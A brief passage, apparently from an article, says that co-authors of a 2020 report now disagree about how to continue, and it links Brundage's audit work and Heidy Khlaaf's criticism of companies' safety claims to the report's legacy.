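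Some of the authors now disagree about how to continue. If Brundage's work on audits is part of the 2020 report's legacy, Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of the companies' safety claims probably is too, since she also helped write the report.
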